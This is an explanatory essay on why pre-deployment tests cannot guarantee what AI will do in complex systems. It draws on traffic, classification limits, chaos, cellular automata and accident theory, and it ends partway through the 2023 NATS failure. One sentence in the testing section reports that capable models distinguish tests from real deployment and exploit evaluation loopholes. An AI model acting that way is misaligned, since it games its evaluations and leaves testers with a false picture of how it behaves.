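# Complex systems and the limits of predicting what deployed AI will do

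## What a complex system is and what it means to predict a deployed AI

A complex system is one whose behaviour depends on interactions among its parts, so studying the parts separately is not enough to predict that behaviour. Cells, brains, stock markets and cities are common examples. Organisations now use artificial intelligence (AI) inside such systems to time traffic signals, sort applications for benefits or pick tax returns for inspection. They usually test the AI first. Whether an AI that passes its tests will produce good results depends on what the tests measure and on how much of the result the AI determines by itself.

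City traffic is a simple example of the difficulty. On an empty road, a car's distance is its speed multiplied by time, so a car at a steady 60 kilometres an hour will be 10 kilometres further on after ten minutes. In a city, the car's speed keeps changing. It depends on signals, pedestrians, road works and the gap to the car in front, whose speed depends on the car in front of that one. To predict one car, an observer also has to predict the cars near it, and then the cars near those.

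The complexity researcher Carlos Gershenson used this example in an article for The Conversation (2025), where he wrote that the car can be predicted precisely "only a few minutes into the future". In *Facing Complexity* (2011), he had put the limit at not much more than two minutes. He derives neither figure, and the true limit must differ between a motorway at night and a city centre at rush hour, so both are order-of-magnitude estimates at best.

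The article is mainly about medicine. A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in early 2025 would let AI systems prescribe drugs autonomously. Gershenson argues against allowing this without human oversight, partly because patients who look alike in the data can have different illnesses. He also briefly mentions his work over 25 years on traffic light coordination, bureaucracies and the detection of tax evasion. He writes that systems in these fields can be highly effective but are never perfect. He does not explain what AI does in each field. In traffic control, software sets signal timing and suggests routes to drivers. In public offices, it sorts applications, scores claimants or issues decisions that officials used to make. In tax enforcement, a model scores returns for suspicion, and inspectors audit those with high scores.

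### Components, interactions and emergence

A component is any part that someone can test separately, such as a model, a database, an office or a human reviewer. Two components interact when the state or output of one changes what the other does. A socio-technical system is a set of people, organisations, rules and machines that together produce an outcome.

In *The Missing Variable*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) consider a station that fuels ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI model forecasts, 200 seconds ahead, whether leaking gas will pass the lower flammability limit, the lowest concentration at which it can burn. Operators in a control room can then trigger safety barriers before an automatic emergency shutdown does. The system's components include the sensors, the model, the operators and the company's procedures. In one example of how these might interact, a minor sensor glitch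 affects the forecast while an operator already has slight doubts about the AI, and together these lead the operator to ignore a critical warning. The example is hypothetical, but it shows how separate checks on the sensor and the operator could both give acceptable results despite this risk.

Many machines have numerous parts without being complex in this sense. *Towards a Theory for Bio - Cyber Physical Systems Modelling* (2016) gives clockwork as its example of a merely complicated system, because understanding it takes time and talent but its organisation is deterministic and computable. The vocabulary is not settled, however. *Understanding complexity via network theory* (2020) calls a system complicated if no short description can characterise it, which would make a long list of random digits complicated even though the digits do not interact. *Challenges in Complex Systems Science*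 (2012) reports no agreement on a precise definition of "complex" either. *How can we think the complex?* treats complexity as a matter of degree that grows with the number of components and of connections between them, and holds that one can at best rank some systems against others. Evaluation does not need a sharp line, because a test of the parts reveals less about an outcome the more that outcome depends on interactions.

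Emergence is behaviour of a whole system that arises from interactions between its components. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, define it as system behaviour that nobody can deduce or explain from the behaviour of the single components, and add that a system can behave badly even when its components behave well. An emergent failure is emergent behaviour that causes harm no component shows when tested alone. Flehmig and his co-authors give automation complacency as an example: when inattentive, untrained operators work with a highly reliable AI, it can happen that nobody checks the machine any more.

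The definition leaves open how unpredictable such a system is. The philosopher Mark Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, calls a property weakly emergent if one can derive it from complete facts about the parts and their interactions, but only by simulating every step. His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A living cell survives a step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. One starting pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, throws off fragments in all directions, and one can't tell at a glance from the rules whether it will grow forever. Running the game shows that it settles down after 1,103 steps.

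Strong emergence is the claim that the whole has causal powers that could not be derived from its parts, however long the derivation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* attributes a developed version to C. D. Broad, who wrote in 1925 that even complete knowledge of the parts, in isolation or in other wholes, would not be enough to deduce the behaviour of the whole. Interest in the idea today comes largely from the problem of consciousness. Bedau finds no evidence that it plays any role in current science, and nothing about traffic or tax offices requires it. Weak emergence is enough to make prediction hard. Under weak emergence, a simulation could in principle show what a deployed AI will bring about, provided the modeller has all the facts about the parts, which in a socio-technical system include what people will do.

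### Three things one may try to predict

"Predicting what an AI will do" can mean predicting a single output, an average error, or the outcome of the whole system in use. People who disagree about whether AI is predictable sometimes have different meanings in mind.

A single output is the model's response to one input. If the model has no random element, it gives the same response every time, so testers can find that response by running it once. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so testers can instead estimate how often each response occurs.

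Average error is the share of cases that a model gets wrong, measured over many cases. If cases of type i make up a share pᵢ of all cases, and the model errs on a share eᵢ of them, the average error is the sum of pᵢ × eᵢ over all types. It therefore depends on both the model and the mix of cases, which engineers call the operational profile. If 90% of cases are easy, with an error rate of 1%, and 10% are hard, with an error rate of 20%, the average error is 2.9%. If hard cases rise to 30% of the total, the average error rises to 6.7%, even though the model is the same.

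The system outcome is what happens to people, goods or money once everything is running, such as whether ships take on fuel without a fire or eligible families receive their benefits. A model's average error affects this outcome but does not determine it. Suppose the hydrogen model gives warning of 95 out of every 100 dangerous leaks, and operators act on 60% of its warnings because they have seen many false alarms. Operators would then intervene early in 57 out of every 100 leaks, but a test of the model alone would measure only the 95% warning rate.

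Formal risk assessment also often stops short of the system outcome. Flehmig and colleagues describe the traditional expression for risk as a set of triplets ⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩, each giving an accident scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. They reviewed standards and research papers on risk assessment and found no formula with an explicit term for how well the AI, the operators and the organisation fit together. They propose scaling the whole expression by a factor between 0 and 2, which is below 1 when the fit is good and above 1 when it is bad. They suggest proxies for fit, such as operator competence and safety culture, but give no formula for combining them, so the factor is mostly a placeholder.

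### What tests before release measure

Pre-deployment testing covers any check made before general use. Its main forms differ in how much of the surrounding system they include.

| Kind of test | What testers do | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark or held-out test set | Compare the model's answers with known answers, on cases kept out of its training | Single outputs, and average error for that mix of cases |
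| Scripted or hostile inputs | Send prepared inputs, often chosen to provoke failure | Single outputs; no average, since the inputs are not a fair sample |
| Integration test | Connect the model to the software and databases it will work with | The technical part of the system outcome |
| Simulation | Run the AI inside a computer model of its surroundings | System outcome, as far as the modellers included the relevant interactions |
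| User study | Watch people use the AI on set tasks | How individuals and the AI interact over a short time |
| Pilot | Put the AI into limited real use | System outcome, at small scale and for a limited period |

The kinds of study that come closest to the system outcome seem to be the least common, at least in research. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (2026) surveys papers on agentic AI for social good, meaning systems that plan and act over several steps in fields such as disaster relief. It counts 36 conceptual studies, 30 simulations, 12 offline benchmarks, 11 user studies and 5 field studies. These are academic papers, and companies or governments may not publish their pilots, so the count is weak evidence about practice in general. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly criticizes test sets and scripted runs for capturing prompts and responses but leaving out the variety of real users.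 Over-reliance on AI, for instance, builds up over thousands of everyday interactions, so a test that lasts an afternoon will miss it.

Even the simpler measurements have become less reliable for the most capable general-purpose models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) finds that models now more often distinguish test settings from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a model behaves differently under test, testers see a biased sample of its individual outputs, and an average error computed from that sample is biased too.

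### The argument against guarantees

Gershenson's remarks on traffic, put together with these limits on testing, suggest a general argument about deployed AI. It has four premises.

1. The outcome of a deployed AI depends on interactions among the AI, other software, people and institutions.
2. Nobody can list all the relevant interactions beforehand.
3. Tests before release cover only some of them.
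4. The system changes after release.

Therefore, tests before release cannot guarantee the outcome. The sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents in industrial plants uses a related idea about interactions.

Outcomes depend on interactions more in some uses of AI than in others. A program that sorts holiday photographs on one person's phone interacts with very little, so the owner can predict how well it will work almost entirely from its average error. When a model scores benefit claims, the outcomes also depend on caseworkers, deadlines, appeal rules and old databases. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026), which concerns AI in public systems, draws on a body of research according to which model behaviour cannot be understood apart from the institution around it.

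The claim that nobody can list the interactions matters more, and Gershenson's support for it is uneven. In *Facing Complexity* he argues that interactions create new information and even new variables, which no one can specify in advance, and he uses the Game of Life as an example. But all the interactions in the Game of Life can be listed in two sentences. There is just no shortcut from the rules to the result. The example shows weak emergence, but it has no bearing on whether someone could list all the interactions in a benefits office.

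His better argument is that real systems are open, so outside events keep affecting them. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) adds another reason by tracing many effects of AI to how people adapt to it, misuse it or rely on it too much. These habits form after people start using the system. Designers can guess at them, and experience with similar systems improves the guesses, but they seem unlikely ever to anticipate them all.

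Even a complete list of conditions would leave too much to test. Twenty conditions, each present or absent, give more than a million combinations (2²⁰), and a system with random elements needs repeated trials of each. Testers have to choose which combinations to try. They can choose well when they already know which ones matter, and much of that knowledge comes from systems in use.

Gershenson calls a problem non-stationary when it changes while someone is solving it, and he notes that the solution itself often causes the change. For example, tax evaders who learn which returns attract an audit will fill in theirs differently, so test results from before the AI's release will no longer describe the returns being filed.

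This conclusion applies to tests, and engineers have other means of assurance. The hydrogen station's emergency shutdown triggers when gas passes the flammability limit, regardless of what the AI forecast or how the operators interpret it. Its designers isolated it from most of the interactions described above. The shutdown therefore provides something much closer to a guarantee than testing does, although it covers one narrow property and still relies on working sensors and valves.

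Tests can be informative even though they cannot guarantee the outcome. Bedau describes a variant of the Game of Life in which a living cell survives only if exactly three neighbours are alive. Every starting pattern quickly shrinks to a few small, stable or blinking remnants. Observers learned this by testing many patterns. They still have to run a given pattern to find out which remnants it will leave, but for many purposes they don't need to know. Similarly, a city that wants shorter average traffic delays does not need to know where each car will be. This regularity in the Game of Life variant depends on the rules staying the same, as they do in the grid, but a tax office's rules can change.

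Tests also find faults. A model that misreads a common form in the laboratory will probably misread it in the office, and we can know that this needs fixing without understanding the whole office. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues that testing before deployment helps identify certain classes of failure but cannot fully anticipate behaviour in complex social and technical environments. The value of a good result depends on the claim it is used to support. According to *Whose Good, Whose Place?*, a benchmark score supports a claim about task performance but should not be treated as evidence that a system benefits a community or that an institution is ready to use it.

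## Four sources of unpredictability: overlapping data, chaos, irreducible computation and change

Gershenson attributes the limits of prediction to complexity in general, but his examples involve at least four separate difficulties. Cases that look identical in the data can turn out differently. Small measurement errors can grow until a forecast is useless. Some systems can be predicted only by working through every step of their behavior, and some change after people have studied them. Distinguishing these difficulties is useful because a method that helps with one often doesn't help with another.

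### Overlapping data

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as students who will finish their degree on time and those who will finish late. It can use only recorded features. If two students have identical features, the classifier has to treat them alike, so when one finishes on time and the other doesn't, it will get one of them wrong. The table shows this for 100 invented students whose university has recorded only their grades and whether they have a job.

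| Grades | Job | Finish on time | Finish late | Best prediction | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | No | 36 | 4 | On time | 36 |
| High | Yes | 12 | 8 | On time | 12 |
| Low | No | 8 | 12 | Late | 12 |
| Low | Yes | 2 | 18 | Late | 18 |

A classifier that uses only these two features, however large, can do no better than to predict the more common outcome in each row, which gives 78 correct predictions out of 100. This highest possible accuracy is called the classification limit. Jing, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove the general version for two classes in *Data organization limits the predictability of binary classification*. If P(x) and N(x) are the numbers of positive and negative cases with features x, and m is the total number of cases, the limit is (1/m) × Σ max{P(x), N(x)}, summed over every distinct combination of features.

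The limit depends on which features the university records. Suppose it also records who has a scholarship. Among the 20 students with high grades and a job, 12 have a scholarship, and 11 of those finish on time. Of the 8 without a scholarship, only 1 does. A classifier can now get 18 of these 20 students right instead of 12, and the overall limit rises from 78% to 84%. Recording only the original two features for more students would have made the estimate of the old limit more precise without raising the limit.

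A new feature can also raise the calculated limit without making new cases easier to predict. If the university recorded ID numbers, each row would contain one student and the formula would give 100%, but the numbers would be useless for predicting next year's students. Jing and colleagues derive their limit for classifiers fitted and scored on the same cases. On one of their datasets, the limit is 99.98%. A decision tree reaches it, while logistic regression, a simpler method, gets 61.9%. A limit that close to 100% may partly reflect how few cases share all their features. When the researchers split data into training and test cases, a classifier can reach the limit on both only if every combination of features has the same majority class in both.

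Classes can overlap even though measurements such as height or weight rarely match exactly. In *Classification at the Accuracy Limit*, Metzner, Schilling and colleagues (2022) generated two classes of points as round clouds whose centres were one standard deviation apart. The best rule assigns each point to the class with the nearer centre, which is right about 69% of the time. A small neural network and two statistical models all reached that accuracy. Metzner and colleagues also point out that the people who label data can cause the overlap. For example, annotators of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, may have put similar ambiguous pictures into different classes.

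In Metzner's example the limit is known because the researchers made the data themselves. With real data, researchers have to estimate it. *The Art of Misclassification* (Franco, Febres and colleagues, 2025), which Gershenson co-wrote, proposes a measure based on entropy, a way to quantify uncertainty. The entropy is zero when the features determine a case's class and highest when they give no information about it. The limit is one minus the entropy. When all cases have the same features, the entropy is H = 1 − max p(β), where p(β) is the share of cases in class β. For the 20 students with high grades and a job, the larger share is 0.6, so H is 0.4 and the limit is 60%. Averaging over all 100 students again gives 78%. The measure therefore gives much the same result as an older quantity in statistics, the accuracy of the best possible guess.

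To estimate the limit from real data, Franco and colleagues look at each case's neighbours, either all cases within some distance or a fixed number of the closest ones. They find the share of the most common class among those neighbours and average it over the dataset. The estimate depends on the size of the neighbourhood. If the features are continuous and the distance is very small, cases have no neighbours of another class, and the estimate approaches 100% whatever the true limit is. If the distance takes in the whole dataset, the estimate is the share of the most common class. With plentiful data, a short distance can still include many neighbours, but with sparse data no distance works well. Franco and colleagues suggest having at least 20 cases for every possible combination of feature values. By that rule, half a million people would be enough for 14 yes-or-no features, which have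 16,384 combinations, but not for 15. They concede that the rule is rough, because real cases cluster in some combinations and leave others empty.

On most real datasets, the method's estimated limit was close to the average accuracy of the best classifier, but on several, classifiers exceeded it. In one of these, six attributes fully determine each car's rating. A small decision tree can learn the rating perfectly, but the estimated limit was well below the models' accuracy because many cars' nearest neighbours had a different rating. The mathematical limit still holds for given features, but an estimate of it doesn't prove that no classifier can do better. Franco and colleagues have firmer evidence that a bigger model doesn't overcome overlap. On artificial data with a calculated limit of 75%, a large neural network did worse than a small one.

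In an article that Stuff reprinted from The Conversation, Gershenson describes how he and his students tried to predict who would finish a degree on time (three, four or five years, depending on the degree). They had records on over 500,000 people who studied at Mexico's national university, the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México, from 2008 to 2020. They tried several popular algorithms and developed one of their own, and the best was about 80% accurate. Many students had the same grades, age, gender, socioeconomic status and other features, yet some finished on time and others did not. He adds that more data would bring diminishing returns, and that one more percentage point of accuracy might require data on 100 times as many students.

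The 80% is hard to interpret because Gershenson does not give the share of students who finished on time. If that share was near 20% or 80%, a program that gave the same answer for everyone would have done about as well. The limit may also be higher than 80%, since all the algorithms may have missed the same pattern. Counting the students with identical data but different outcomes, as in the table, would give stronger evidence of a limit, but he reports no such count.

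Different records might also allow better predictions. *Predicting time to graduation at a large enrollment American university* (Aiken, De Bin and colleagues, 2020) studied 160,933 students and found that enrolment factors, such as a change of major, improved predictions more than grades or school results. But students may change their major well into a degree, so a university that waits for this information has to predict later. Some causes are missing from any early record. Gershenson mentions unemployment, pregnancy and deaths in the family, which can come after the first year and affect when a student finishes. When no recorded feature separates the cases, a sensible system would pass them to someone who can find out more, such as a student adviser, or a doctor who can order another test.

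### Chaos

A chaotic system follows fixed rules with no random element, but small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Weather is the standard example. If forecasters start with an error δ, then after a time t the error is roughly δ × e^(λt), where λ is the rate at which errors grow (mathematicians call it the Lyapunov exponent). The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size that its users can tolerate, Δ. Solving for t gives the forecast horizon:

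t ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Because of the logarithm, better measurement extends the horizon only a little. Suppose errors double every day, so that λ is about 0.69 per day. If temperature measurements are accurate to 0.1 degrees and people will accept an error of 3 degrees, the horizon is 4.9 days. With instruments ten times as accurate, it is 8.2 days, and each further tenfold improvement adds the same ln(10)/λ, or 3.3 days. A 30-day forecast would need a starting error of about three billionths of a degree. These numbers are illustrative, and the formula is optimistic in assuming that the forecasters' model of the atmosphere is perfect.

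Forecasters partly get around this by measuring again and issuing a new forecast. They also run the same model many times from slightly different starting states and report how many runs produce rain. Both methods work well for decisions that can wait until tomorrow's forecast, but less well for a decision that someone has to make now about next month.

The same limit applies to machine learning. In 2026 the University of Cambridge announced work by Matthew Colbrook, Igor Mezić and Alexei Stepanenko on when algorithms can learn a system's behaviour from data. Predictions for chaotic systems were accurate in the short term but unreliable in the long term. According to the announcement, a similar instability might explain why chatbots make up facts in long answers, since a small change in a question can lead to a different answer. This is a conjecture, and the test on real data described in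 the announcement concerned Arctic sea ice.

It is less clear how much of the uncertainty in traffic comes from chaos. In *Facing Complexity*, Gershenson writes that a minimal change in one vehicle's path can have major effects across a city. But most of the causes he lists, such as distracted drivers, children playing and street merchants, are things nobody has recorded. A navigation company that knew every driver's destination could predict traffic much better, and the gain could be far larger than the formula gives for measuring the cars' positions ten times more accurately.

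### Irreducible computation

Prediction can be laborious even when we know the rules and the starting state exactly. A simple example is Rule 110, which updates a row of cells that each contain 0 or 1. A cell's next value is 0 if the current values of the cell and its two neighbours, read from left to right, are 111, 100 or 000, and 1 otherwise. From a single 1 in a row of 0s, the pattern grows to the left: 11, then 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001. Later, structures appear that move along the row, collide and change one another.

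Rule 250 is just as short. Starting from a single 1, it produces a regular checkerboard, so anyone can write down the millionth row without working out the rows before it. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for Rule 110, and there is good reason to doubt that a general one exists. With a suitable starting row, Rule 110 can perform any computation that a computer can, so a general shortcut for it would be a shortcut for every computer program. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls such systems "computationally irreducible". An observer generally has to go through about a million steps to find out what the millionth row looks like.

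A fast computer can predict what Rule 110 will do on a slow one by running a copy. It can reach the millionth row while the slow computer is still on the thousandth, and every cell will be right. So although Gershenson concludes that nobody can know Rule 110's future "without actually running it", irreducibility doesn't rule out prediction, but means that it takes a lot of computation. A simulation of city traffic can also run faster than the traffic itself, but only because its designers leave out most of what real drivers see and do. It predicts well only if they keep the parts that matter.

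In practice the rules are often unknown. In *Using Agent-Based Models for Prediction in Complex and Wicked Systems*, Polhill, Hare and colleagues (2021) imagine someone who has saved snapshots of an automaton like Rule 110 but forgotten its rule. Only 256 such rules exist, because each of the eight possible neighbourhoods can lead to 0 or 1 (2⁸). The researchers wrote a program that tries them all and eliminates those that don't fit the snapshots. When the second snapshot was about 20 cells wide, the program recovered the true rule in most runs and could then predict by running it. They present this as a counterexample to the claim that complex systems are unpredictable.

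Polhill and colleagues also show that a snapshot of only part of the row limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. At each step, the influence of unobserved cells spreads one cell further in from each edge, so someone who knows 101 cells can predict the middle 21 up to 40 steps ahead. Predicting further ahead requires data on a wider area, as with the car in city traffic.

Searching for the rule quickly becomes hopeless for larger systems. The family of grids that includes the Game of Life has about 10¹⁵⁴ possible rules. Timing makes the search harder still, because people, unlike the cells in Rule 110, seldom act all at once. If ten cells update one after another in an unknown order, ten steps can unfold in about 4 × 10⁶⁵ ways. Polhill and colleagues call such problems intractable, meaning that no feasible amount of computing would solve them by exhaustive search. They distinguish these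 from undecidable problems, which no algorithm could solve even with unlimited time. The distinction matters because people can sometimes make an intractable problem manageable. Traffic engineers, for instance, already know a good deal about how people drive, so they don't have to search every possible rule of driving.

Some learning problems are impossible, however. The Cambridge researchers constructed "adversarial" systems, designed to fool any learning algorithm. They found that algorithms fail mainly because they cannot tell when they have seen enough data, or because the patterns in the system are hidden or hard to tell apart. They also rank problems by how many successive steps of learning a solution needs. For the worst problems, the best algorithm does no better than a coin toss, even with infinite data. This doesn't contradict Polhill and colleagues, whose argument relies on a finite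 list of possible rules that data can narrow down, which nobody has for an ocean or a city.

Still, the existence of unlearnable systems does not show that any particular traffic network or tax office is unlearnable. The same team produced an algorithm that calculates bounds on its own error. According to the university, it outperformed leading AI models on more than 40 years of sea ice data, using a standard laptop. Error bounds like these would help anyone who deploys a predictive model judge which of its predictions to trust.

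### Change

Unlike the rules of Rule 110, those of a benefits office or a city's traffic change. Gershenson argues that the traditional way to solve a problem is to specify it completely and then find the best solution. This works for a bridge, since gravity will be the same when the bridge is finished. If a problem changes faster than engineers can optimise, their solution is out of date before they can use it. Suppose a city takes six months to survey its traffic and calculate the best signal timings, and a large employer moves across town in the fifth month. A more accurate survey would not have helped, because it would still have measured traffic from before the move.

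Gershenson's alternative to prediction is adaptation, which he defines as a system's ability to change its behaviour when something disturbs it. Prediction instead tries to act before the disturbance has an effect. His model is living things, which have to survive in changing surroundings. In the traffic lights he designed, each light responds to the vehicles approaching or waiting. He writes that the lights adapt at the scale at which the problem changes.

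The case for adaptation is strongest where feedback is quick and single mistakes do little harm. A badly timed traffic light delays some drivers by a minute, and the timing can be corrected at the next change of signal. For a system that prescribes drugs, the feedback may be a patient's death. Predictions about whether students will graduate can't be checked for years, and by then the system will be dealing with different students. Adaptive systems also rely on prediction over short periods. Giving priority to the longest queue, for example, depends on the queue still being there in ten seconds. Gershenson himself accepts that predicting disturbances is desirable where possible.

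Adaptation also makes testing harder. If a model keeps learning once released, after some months it differs from the one the testers examined. Its designers can limit this problem by fixing some of its behaviour in advance. For example, they can let a traffic light adjust its timing freely but prevent it from ever showing green to two crossing streams of traffic, and testers can check that rule before release.

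A fraud model can follow a shift from one familiar trick to another because it has past examples of both, but it has no examples of a trick that nobody has used yet. Polhill and colleagues consider such novelty a more serious obstacle than complexity. They call a system "wicked" if it combines many different kinds of parts with complex interactions and its own workings create new rules and new kinds of parts. If no future state appears in the data, the models that fit the past equally well will together support every possible future, so choosing among those models is futile. Polhill and colleagues think models of wicked systems can still help detect that the current system has begun to give way to another.

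This is a worst case, because new situations usually have something in common with old ones. A new kind of tax fraud still has to involve income, deductions or payments, and experienced inspectors may recognise part of it. But neither a larger archive of old returns nor a faster computer can provide examples of what nobody has done yet. Releasing an AI can itself cause such changes, as people adjust to it.

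### Averages, probabilities and individual cases

Averages are often predictable when individual outcomes are not. In the table of invented students, even the best classifier misclassifies 22 in every 100. But 58 of the 100 finish on time, so if the university admits 10,000 similar students whose outcomes are independent, usually between about 5,720 and 5,880 will finish on time. The university can plan its graduation ceremonies quite accurately without knowing who will attend. Similarly, traffic engineers can estimate how many cars will cross a bridge in the morning rush without predicting the path of any one car.

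This works because the deviations of individual students or cars mostly cancel out. They don't cancel when one event affects many people together, such as a recession that forces thousands of students to take jobs or a crash that closes the bridge. Sometimes people also need to predict an individual case rather than an average, such as whether a drug is safe for a particular patient.

Predictions can also be useful when they only rule something out. Polhill and colleagues count it as a form of predictability when no model that fits the data leads to a particular state of the system. They argue that the history of a complex system normally excludes some futures. Ruling out a future is most useful when people are worried about it, such as a hospital running out of beds this winter.

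The legal scholar Cass Sunstein takes a more pessimistic view in a working paper on whether AI could make central economic planning feasible. According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, he argues that AI will fail for the same reason human planners did, which is that nobody can collect enough data. He draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wrote in 1964 that predicting what will happen next in sufficiently complex systems is impossible. Sunstein's main evidence is a competition in which 160 teams used machine learning to predict what would happen in families with unmarried parents. The teams had years of unusually rich data, but their models did "only slightly better" than chance. His other examples include a coin flip and whether two people will fall in love, which may depend on childhood experiences or that morning's weather.

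These cases lack different kinds of data, so "a shortage of data" is too broad a diagnosis. For the families, different facts about each one would probably help more than records of more families. For the coin, a forecaster would need extremely precise measurements of the toss. Data on what people will do after a new policy don't exist yet. Sunstein allows that an AI that knew "everything about everything" might predict even the most complex events. His claim, like Polhill's, is therefore about what is feasible, although Sunstein is much less hopeful.

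He also concedes that a powerful AI with rich data might give an accurate range of probabilities for an outcome, and that these ranges may narrow as AI improves, though for some problems never by a meaningful amount. This weakens his case against planning more than he seems to allow. A housing department with a reliable range for the number of evictions can decide how many emergency flats to keep ready, even if it cannot predict which families will lose their homes. His evidence on families is a stronger argument against using AI to make decisions about a particular family than against using it to plan. Planners' policies do change how people behave, however, so a range that was accurate for last year's tenants may be wrong once landlords have adjusted to the new rules.

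## Accidents in which every component works as designed

Ruling out a serious accident is harder than predicting an average, and the sociologist Charles Perrow thought it was impossible for some technologies. He developed his theory after the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and set it out in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). He used "normal" to mean that an accident follows from a system's design, even if it happens very rarely.

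### Complexity and tight coupling

According to Perrow, a system is prone to such accidents when it is both interactively complex and tightly coupled. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes interactive complexity as the potential for unplanned interactions that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. In a tightly coupled system, the parts depend on each other with so little slack that a disturbance spreads before anyone can intervene. A post office is loosely coupled, because a sorter can set aside a letter with an unreadable address while the rest of the mail moves on. In a nuclear reactor, heat can keep building up while the operators are still working out what has gone wrong.

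Perrow combined the two properties in a chart and expected normal accidents where complex interactions and tight coupling occur together.

| | Mostly simple interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams | Nuclear plants, aircraft, nuclear weapons |
| Loose coupling | Most manufacturing | Universities, research firms, some government offices |

A university can be very complex, but staff usually have several days to correct a mistake in its timetable. At Three Mile Island, a small local problem quickly became a crisis because the operators misunderstood what was happening in the reactor. But Perrow wrote that "the system caused the accident, not the operators", a line that *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes as typical of his view.

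He did not apply the theory to every disaster. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), he thought the chemical leak at Bhopal in India, the space shuttle Challenger explosion and the Chernobyl accident involved serious management failures and were not inevitable.

His claim that other accidents are inevitable depends on the idea that measures meant to prevent accidents can also cause them. A common measure is redundancy, adding a spare component in case the main one fails. But every safety device is also a new part that can interact with the others. In 1966, as Dulac and colleagues recount, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

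A spare part can also encourage people to take risks. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose rocket joints had a second sealing ring in case the first failed. The second ring reassured the people who decided to launch in cold weather. When the first ring failed, this led the second to fail too.

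Reorganising the staff does not easily prevent these accidents either. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), decentralisation loosens coupling but adds complexity, while centralisation does the reverse. Perrow concluded that people should not build such systems if an accident would have extremely serious consequences.

### Inadequate control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, agrees that complexity and tight coupling raise the risk of accidents, but in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) she attributes accidents to inadequate control over the interactions between components, whether or not any component has failed.

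Suppose a warehouse has an electric lock that stays shut when it loses power, and a fire alarm that cuts the building's power. Both meet their specifications, but in a fire the people inside cannot get out. The owner needs a lock that opens when it loses power. A second alarm or a more reliable lock of the same type would not help. Leveson's real examples include the losses of the Ariane 5 rocket and the Mars Polar Lander spacecraft. She argues that in both cases the components worked as specified and the errors were in the design of the whole system.

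Perrow's accidents, by contrast, start with failures, usually small ones, that combine in unexpected ways. This difference, which Dulac and colleagues point out in a footnote, matters a great deal for testing. Making each component more reliable will prevent some of the accidents that need a failed component, but it would not help the people in the warehouse, where no component failed.

Leveson also treats managers and regulators as parts of a system that can control it badly. At Bhopal, the company had cut staff, postponed maintenance and stopped refrigerating the plant. She argues that these decisions moved the plant towards a state in which any slight error could cause a disaster, so without the actual trigger, something else would have set it off. Perrow's theory excludes Bhopal because the managers were at fault, but Leveson holds that an accident model also has to explain their decisions.

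When every component works as designed, it is hard to name a single cause of an accident. In 1995 an American Airlines plane crashed near Cali, Colombia, after a pilot entered "R" into the flight computer to select a radio beacon called Rozo. The approach chart used R for Rozo, but in the computer R meant Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and the plane turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations, including the pilots' failure to check the course, the mismatch between chart and computer, poor training on duplicate names and the lack of a single international standard. Any one of them would account for the sequence of events, but she argues that preventing similar accidents requires addressing them all.

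If Perrow is right, complex and tightly coupled systems will have serious accidents however good their managers are, and more safety devices will not solve the problem. Leveson's model does not imply this, and it suggests that two nuclear plants can differ greatly in risk if engineers design them differently. It also leads us to expect accidents in which nothing has broken, even in a system as small as the warehouse. Perrow's theory gives no particular reason to expect such accidents.

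Leveson's model is harder to refute, however, because investigators can find a poorly controlled interaction after almost any accident. It is more useful as a guide to design, and Leveson's *STPA Handbook* presents a hazard-analysis method for finding unsafe interactions during development. Dulac and colleagues also argue that Perrow considered only redundancy as a way to make systems safer. Engineers can replace a hazardous material, remove unnecessary complexity or loosen the coupling between parts. They can also limit the harm from an accident without knowing how it will start, as a ship's designers do by providing lifeboats.

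### The UK flight-planning failure of 28 August 2023

NATS, the company that controls air traffic over the UK, uses software to turn airlines' flight plans into information for its controllers. On a bank holiday Monday in August 2023, one valid plan stopped this software for almost six hours. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes the incident, which an independent panel investigated at the request of the Civil Aviation Authority, the UK's aviation regulator.

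The plan, for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, listed waypoints, which are named positions along the route. Before it reached NATS, the European agency Eurocontrol converted it to a standard format and added more waypoints, as it normally does. The NATS software received the result at 08:32 and tried to identify the part of the route in UK airspace.

1. It identified a waypoint called APSOV as the place where the flight would enter UK airspace.
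2. It looked for the place where the flight would leave. It rejected the first two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan.
3. The next candidate was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The original plan did contain a DVL, so the software accepted it. But that DVL was Devil's Lake in North Dakota.
4. The flight now appeared to leave UK airspace before entering it. The software raised a critical error, disconnected itself from the controllers' system and went into maintenance mode so that it could not pass on corrupt data.
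5. The backup took over, received the same plan, ran the same software and shut down as well.

All this took about 20 seconds. The backup stood in a separate room with its own power supply and data feed, which offered good protection against a broken machine or a power cut but none against an error in the shared software.

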